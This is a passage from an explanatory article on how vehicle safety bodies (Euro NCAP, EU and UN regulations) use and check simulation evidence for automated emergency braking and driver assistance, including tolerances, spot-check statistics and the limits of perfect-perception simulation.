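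A measure that varies in every run, such as the closest distance to another road user, gives more information per test. It helps with failures that develop gradually, such as braking that starts a little later each time. But a detector that overlooks a child in dark clothing may have shown nothing unusual in hundreds of ordinary runs. Luo and colleagues note that their method covers only averages and has yet to be extended to the worst cases.

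Conditions outside the recorded data also cause problems for the theoretical limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, explains that making two sets of images look alike can't supply labels for kinds of images missing from the labelled set. According to *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), part of an earlier limit is undefined where one set contains inputs that the other lacks.

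Staged scenes with dummies can supply some of the missing pairs. Each group, such as children at night, still needs its own real tests, because a correlation measured on cars in daylight may not hold for it. If nobody has recorded or staged a condition, n is zero and the estimator has no real result to correct.

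## What rating bodies and regulators accept as evidence

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings in Europe, has accepted some simulated braking and steering tests from manufacturers since January 2026. The European Union and the United Nations allow simulation as part of the evidence for certain automated driving functions. None of the three limits how much a synthetic camera image may differ from a photograph, and Euro NCAP's procedure works without camera images.

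### Predicting the results of tests that nobody runs

Euro NCAP now rates more situations than a laboratory could run on a track. For example, the test in which the car ahead suddenly brakes used to have four cases, according to *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* by Palao, Schram and colleagues. It now has up to 77, from eleven combinations of speeds and seven impact positions.

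Each scenario forms a grid, and the manufacturer predicts a colour for every cell. Euro NCAP (2026) bases the colour in most braking tests on the speed at impact. In a test at 60 km/h, green means no collision, yellow an impact at up to 10 km/h, orange up to 20 km/h, brown up to 30 km/h and red anything faster. A green cell earns the full score, yellow three quarters of it, orange half, brown a quarter and red nothing.

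A laboratory then tests randomly chosen cells with a real car, leaving out those predicted to be red. For each scenario, Euro NCAP selects three to five cells from the "Standard Range" and two from the "Extended Range", which has higher speeds and smaller overlaps. Because results vary between laboratories, Euro NCAP allows 2 km/h either way before it rejects a colour. If a test contradicts the prediction, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and both must confirm the prediction.

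### From the dossier to the spot check

A manufacturer can base its predictions on simulation if the simulation passes a check of its own. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The manufacturer describes the simulation, its models and the car's sensors in a dossier. It also runs prescribed cells both on a track and in the simulation, and compares the results using Euro NCAP's scripts.
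2. It uses the simulation to predict the colours.
3. Euro NCAP selects cells at random. The manufacturer supplies its simulated data for them, and Euro NCAP runs the same cells on a track.
4. Euro NCAP calculates how well the simulated and physical runs agree.
5. If they don't agree well enough, the manufacturer may simulate again.

Euro NCAP groups similar scenarios, such as all those in which something crosses the car's path. If fewer than 75 per cent of the physical checks in a group meet the criteria, Euro NCAP rejects the simulation for the whole group.

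The criteria compare the simulated and physical runs on when the car brakes or warns the driver and on its speed at impact. The table gives the largest differences allowed in the March 2025 version. Euro NCAP printed these limits in square brackets, which means that more data are needed to confirm them, but the 75 per cent rule has no brackets. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance* web page now lists version 1.1 of the procedure, so the tolerances in force may be different.

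| Scenario group | Start of emergency braking | Warning to the driver | Impact speed | Distance left after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road user ahead in the same lane | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±1.0 m/s | ±1.0 m |
| Car turning across a road user's path | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±1.0 m/s | – |
| Road user crossing | ±0.25 s | ±0.5 s | ±1.0 m/s | – |

For systems that steer a car back from the edge of the road, the distance to the edge may differ by 0.2 m.

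The manufacturer's simulated deceleration curve must also match the shape of the measured one. A standard formula, ISO/TS 18571, scores the match between 0 and 1. Euro NCAP's provisional minimum is 0.5, which is low, since scores up to 0.58 are classed as poor on the standard's scale.

### How strict the tolerances are

The car in the earlier example, travelling at 50 km/h, has to brake fully from 10.7 m to stop in time. If it starts a quarter of a second later, it covers another 3.5 m first and hits the pedestrian at 28 km/h. That error exceeds the 3.6 km/h tolerance for impact speed. But if the simulated car stops 4 m short of the pedestrian and the real one only half a metre short, the two runs count as matching because neither car hits anyone, even though a slightly later detection would have caused a collision in the real run.

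The Extended Range has no tolerance for the start of braking and only compares the curves. Before scoring that comparison, Euro NCAP shifts the simulated curve in time so that both cars start braking together. A simulated car that brakes much too early can therefore still score well, and the error is detected only if the impact speeds differ enough to change the colour. Euro NCAP's *Data Acquisition And Assessment Criteria Calculation* (2026), which defines how to process the measurements, still has "To be updated" where the calculation of the braking start should be.

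Track tests vary too, which explains some of the leniency. Euro NCAP accepts a run in which the test car is up to 1 km/h too fast. If the braking system leaves no margin, a car that would just stop from 50 km/h hits the target at about 10 km/h when it starts from 51, because √(51² − 50²) is about 10. A perfect simulation of the nominal 50 km/h test would predict no impact, an error of about 10 km/h when only 3.6 km/h is permitted.

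The 75 per cent rule applies to a whole group of scenarios, so a simulation can be accepted even if it is wrong about the most difficult part of the group. If a manufacturer simulates every crossing scenario, the July 2026 test protocol has the laboratory make five checks in each of nine pedestrian and cyclist scenarios and seven in each of two scenarios with cars and motorcycles. Of these 59 checks, 45 have to meet the criteria. Fifteen of the 59 involve pedestrians at night. If the rule is unchanged in version 1.1, a simulation could disagree with the track on 14 of those 15 and still be accepted.

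The spot checks also miss many errors. The scenario with an adult pedestrian crossing from the near side covers six speeds and five impact positions, a grid of 30 cells. If the manufacturer has wrongly predicted green for three of them and Euro NCAP draws five cells at random, there is a 57 per cent chance that it misses all three.

The comparisons prescribed in the first step cover only part of the group they qualify. For road users ahead in the same lane, all the prescribed cells involve a stationary car approached at 10 to 50 km/h, but the group also includes pedestrians and cyclists ahead, motorcycles and oncoming cars. Euro NCAP considers head-on tests too dangerous for its regular programme, so the manufacturer supplies simulated or in-house track data for randomly chosen cells. Euro NCAP may still run such a test itself, but if it doesn't, the result can come from a simulation that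 has been compared only with other kinds of test.

The March 2025 text also does not require new physical checks when a manufacturer simulates again after a poor match, so the manufacturer could adjust the simulation until it fits runs whose results are already known. Agreement reached by tuning is weak evidence, as with the tracker settings for Virtual KITTI.

### What perfect perception leaves out

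Euro NCAP allows manufacturers to assume perfect perception throughout the simulation, which matches the "ideal" sensor model in ISO's 2025 draft standard. The virtual sensors must have the same positions, opening angles and range as the real ones, and the software that decides when to brake should be similar to the car's. The virtual pedestrian must have the same dimensions as the physical dummy, but it can be a plain grey box because nothing in the simulation has to recognise it as a person. Manufacturers upload positions, speeds, accelerations and the times of warnings, but no camera images.

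Euro NCAP's definition of perfect perception also specifies that an object appears once it is classified "as by the physical sensors". This seems to let manufacturers include the real system's detection delay in the simulation. But that delay is measured on the real car and entered as an input, so the simulation cannot show whether the camera would take longer to detect a person in a dark coat or miss them altogether.

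Manufacturers may use a more realistic camera model, but they gain nothing from it in this procedure, and Euro NCAP has no criterion for judging one. A passed simulation is evidence about the braking logic and the car's movement.

A simulation with perfect perception cannot reproduce the error of detecting a pedestrian who isn't there. Euro NCAP deals with needless braking separately. If a car tested at 40 km/h or more reduces its speed by over 35 km/h, the manufacturer has to show in a dossier that the system rarely brakes without cause on real roads. Euro NCAP may check this with test scenarios in which the car should not react.

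In the physical spot checks, the camera has to detect a real dummy on a test track. If it fails, the car brakes late or not at all, and the run no longer matches the simulation. The checks can therefore reveal camera errors, but only in the cells that Euro NCAP selects and with dummies of standard appearance.

### Glare, weather, clutter and clothing

Real streets vary more than a test track, and in 2026 Euro NCAP began awarding points for coping with that variety. It calls each kind of variation a "robustness layer". Some layers test decision and control, for example by making the pedestrian walk faster or start closer to the car's path. Euro NCAP chooses one of these layers at random for each scenario, and the laboratory applies it in the Standard Range checks. Manufacturers can use virtual testing to predict the results, which is reasonable because a simulation with perfect perception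 can show how the braking logic responds to a faster pedestrian.

The perception layers change what the sensors receive:

| Perception layer | Example | Can Euro NCAP ask for a track test? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of road user | A rider on a standing scooter instead of a bicycle | No |
| Appearance | Different colour, shape or accessories | No |
| Weather | Rain, fog, dirt or ice | No |
| Low sun | Glare by day | No |
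| Darkness | Daytime scenarios repeated at 1 lux | Yes |
| Headlamp glare | A stationary car in the next lane with its lights on | Yes |
| Clutter | Traffic signs, bins or other people nearby | Yes |
| Obstruction | A different arrangement of the vehicles that hide a pedestrian | Yes |

The laboratory does not routinely run any of these tests. For pedestrian crossings, the clutter and obstruction layouts come from Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) and are chosen at random. The result in these pedestrian tests only has to stay out of the red band, so a car that drives at 60 km/h towards a pedestrian among street furniture and hits them at 30 km/h would still pass.

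In earlier research, Palao and colleagues tested four cars on variations of two scenarios, a pedestrian crossing from the far side and a stationary car ahead. The variations included speed bumps, a parked car, traffic cones, a high-visibility jacket, a dark dress, two people walking together and a cyclist partly hiding the pedestrian. Some cars that did well in the standard test braked far less effectively after small changes, such as a parked vehicle beside the lane, cones along the car's path or a partly hidden pedestrian.

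A row of cones changes the camera's image but not the pedestrian's position in a perfect list of objects. If the cones make the camera lose the pedestrian, a simulation that complies with Euro NCAP's procedure will still show the car stopping in time, giving false confidence. The loss may also come from the software reacting differently to a crowded scene, and Palao and colleagues did not try to separate the two causes.

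Palao and colleagues describe this research as early and qualitative, and four cars can't represent the market. Variations in decision and control, such as a change in the target's speed or direction, reduced performance more often than variations in the perception layers, but they consider it too early to say which kind matters more.

The robustness layers also count for little in the rating. About 80 per cent of the score for frontal collisions comes from the Standard Range, 10 per cent from the Extended Range and 10 per cent from the robustness layers. For the pedestrian crossing from the near side, six of the ten applicable layers concern perception, and together they are worth roughly 6 per cent of that scenario's score, or 1 per cent for each layer the manufacturer claims. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car can still earn a moderate to good rating with limited robustness, but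 they expect the layers to count for more in later versions.

### What counts as evidence for the perception layers

For the perception layers, manufacturers submit evidence from real driving. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026), also called Technical Bulletin CA 003, lists five sources for it:

- targeted drives to collect training data for the perception system
- long-term studies with a few instrumented cars
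- large campaigns with test drivers
- data from customers' cars
- tests on a track

The template does not provide for synthetic images. It mentions simulation only in passing, where Euro NCAP notes that recordings from test campaigns can also support "re-simulations" during development. A manufacturer may train a detector on thousands of synthetic images of low sun, but it needs real recordings to claim the glare layer.

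For each source except track tests, the template has fields for the distance driven and the shares of night driving, wet roads and snow. It also has fields for the detection rate, classification accuracy and the rate of needless braking. Manufacturers can leave fields empty if the figures are unavailable or commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP wants to establish whether a manufacturer has made reasonable efforts to validate the system. It does not compare the figures between manufacturers or set a minimum, and it accepts some loss of performance as long as the function remains available.

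One column is for the detection rate on the training dataset. A network usually does better on images it was trained on than on new ones, so a figure from this column would probably be too favourable.

Manufacturers also have to supply at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds for each layer and type of road user they claim. All eight layers apply to pedestrians, so the minimum for pedestrians is 24 clips, or up to two minutes of video. The clips can show that the system has detected someone in fog at least three times, but not how often it fails to. A detector that misses one pedestrian in ten would still detect three in a row 73 per cent of the time, and the manufacturer chooses which clips to send.

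Palao and colleagues concede that Euro NCAP is not fully independent in this part of its assessment, and they call the reliance on manufacturers' data a transitional measure. For 2029 and later, they expect tests to cover wider ranges of speeds, positions and environmental conditions, which they think will require more real-world testing, simulation and synthetic environments. If Euro NCAP then accepts synthetic images of glare or rain as evidence, it will need a criterion for whether a camera system responds to them as it does to real glare or rain. Its current procedure has no such criterion.

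### Credibility assessment in EU law

The European Union has a framework that could cover camera models. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles and cars that park themselves with no one on board. It does not apply to driver assistance, but it shows what European authorities expect of a simulation. A manufacturer that uses virtual tests must submit a credibility assessment, a documented case that the simulation is accurate enough for its stated use. The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving systems use the same approach.

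Euro NCAP mostly compares results. A credibility assessment also covers how the manufacturer built the simulation and who was responsible for it:

1. **Management.** The manufacturer records the versions of all models and tools, the origin of the data behind them, and the qualifications of the people who built and used them.
2. **Purpose and limits.** It describes what the simulation is for, what it assumes and where it stops being valid. It also assesses how serious the consequences of a wrong result would be.
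3. **Verification.** It checks that the program calculates correctly and finds out which inputs influence the results most.
4. **Validation.** It compares the simulation with physical measurements, explains its choice of measures and accuracy limits, and estimates the remaining uncertainty.

The manufacturer can validate sensor models in stages. It may test the camera model first alone, for instance with test charts, then with the virtual surroundings, and finally in the complete chain with the simulated vehicle. Each later stage can reveal errors that the previous one cannot.

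The kind of sensor model determines what the manufacturer has to validate. To test in simulation whether the camera detects people, the manufacturer would have to show that the perception system makes the same detections and mistakes on simulated images as on real ones.

A simulation is credible only in the conditions its validation covered. In Reway and colleagues' test hall, simulated results were close to the real ones by day and at night but not in fog. A manufacturer with those results could rely on the simulation for daytime tests and perhaps for tests in similar night-time light, but would have to test in fog by other means.

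The regulation does not specify a camera score, a maximum difference in detection rate or a minimum number of paired scenes. The manufacturer proposes the measures and limits, and the approval authority decides whether they are sufficient. One manufacturer might submit FID scores for its images, and another a frame-by-frame comparison of a frozen detector's output on matching real and synthetic images. The second would be far better evidence, but the regulation relies on the authority's experts to recognise that. Track tests and drives on public roads remain part of the approval.

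### The UN rules

Many countries outside Europe, including Japan, recognise approvals under UN vehicle regulations. The UN's guidelines combine simulation with track tests, tests in real traffic, an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes and monitoring of the vehicles in service. Virtual tests can therefore cover many more situations than physical tests without being the only evidence for any safety claim.

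The guidelines are not binding. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible for vehicle rules, scheduled a June 2026 vote on a binding regulation for automated driving systems. A new UN regulation takes effect no sooner than six months after the UN notifies member countries, so this one could not apply before the very end of 2026.

For driver assistance, the most relevant text is UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024. It covers driver control assistance systems, which continuously steer the car and control its speed while the driver supervises. Manufacturers may use simulation to support their case, and an annex sets out principles for assessing the simulation's credibility, much like those in the EU regulation. The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety documentation and tests the car on a track and on public roads. These tests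 should reveal whether a camera system works only on synthetic images, provided they include the conditions in which it fails.

UN Regulation No. 152 covers automatic emergency braking for cars. For approval, the car has to brake on a test track for physical targets that represent a car, a pedestrian and a cyclist.
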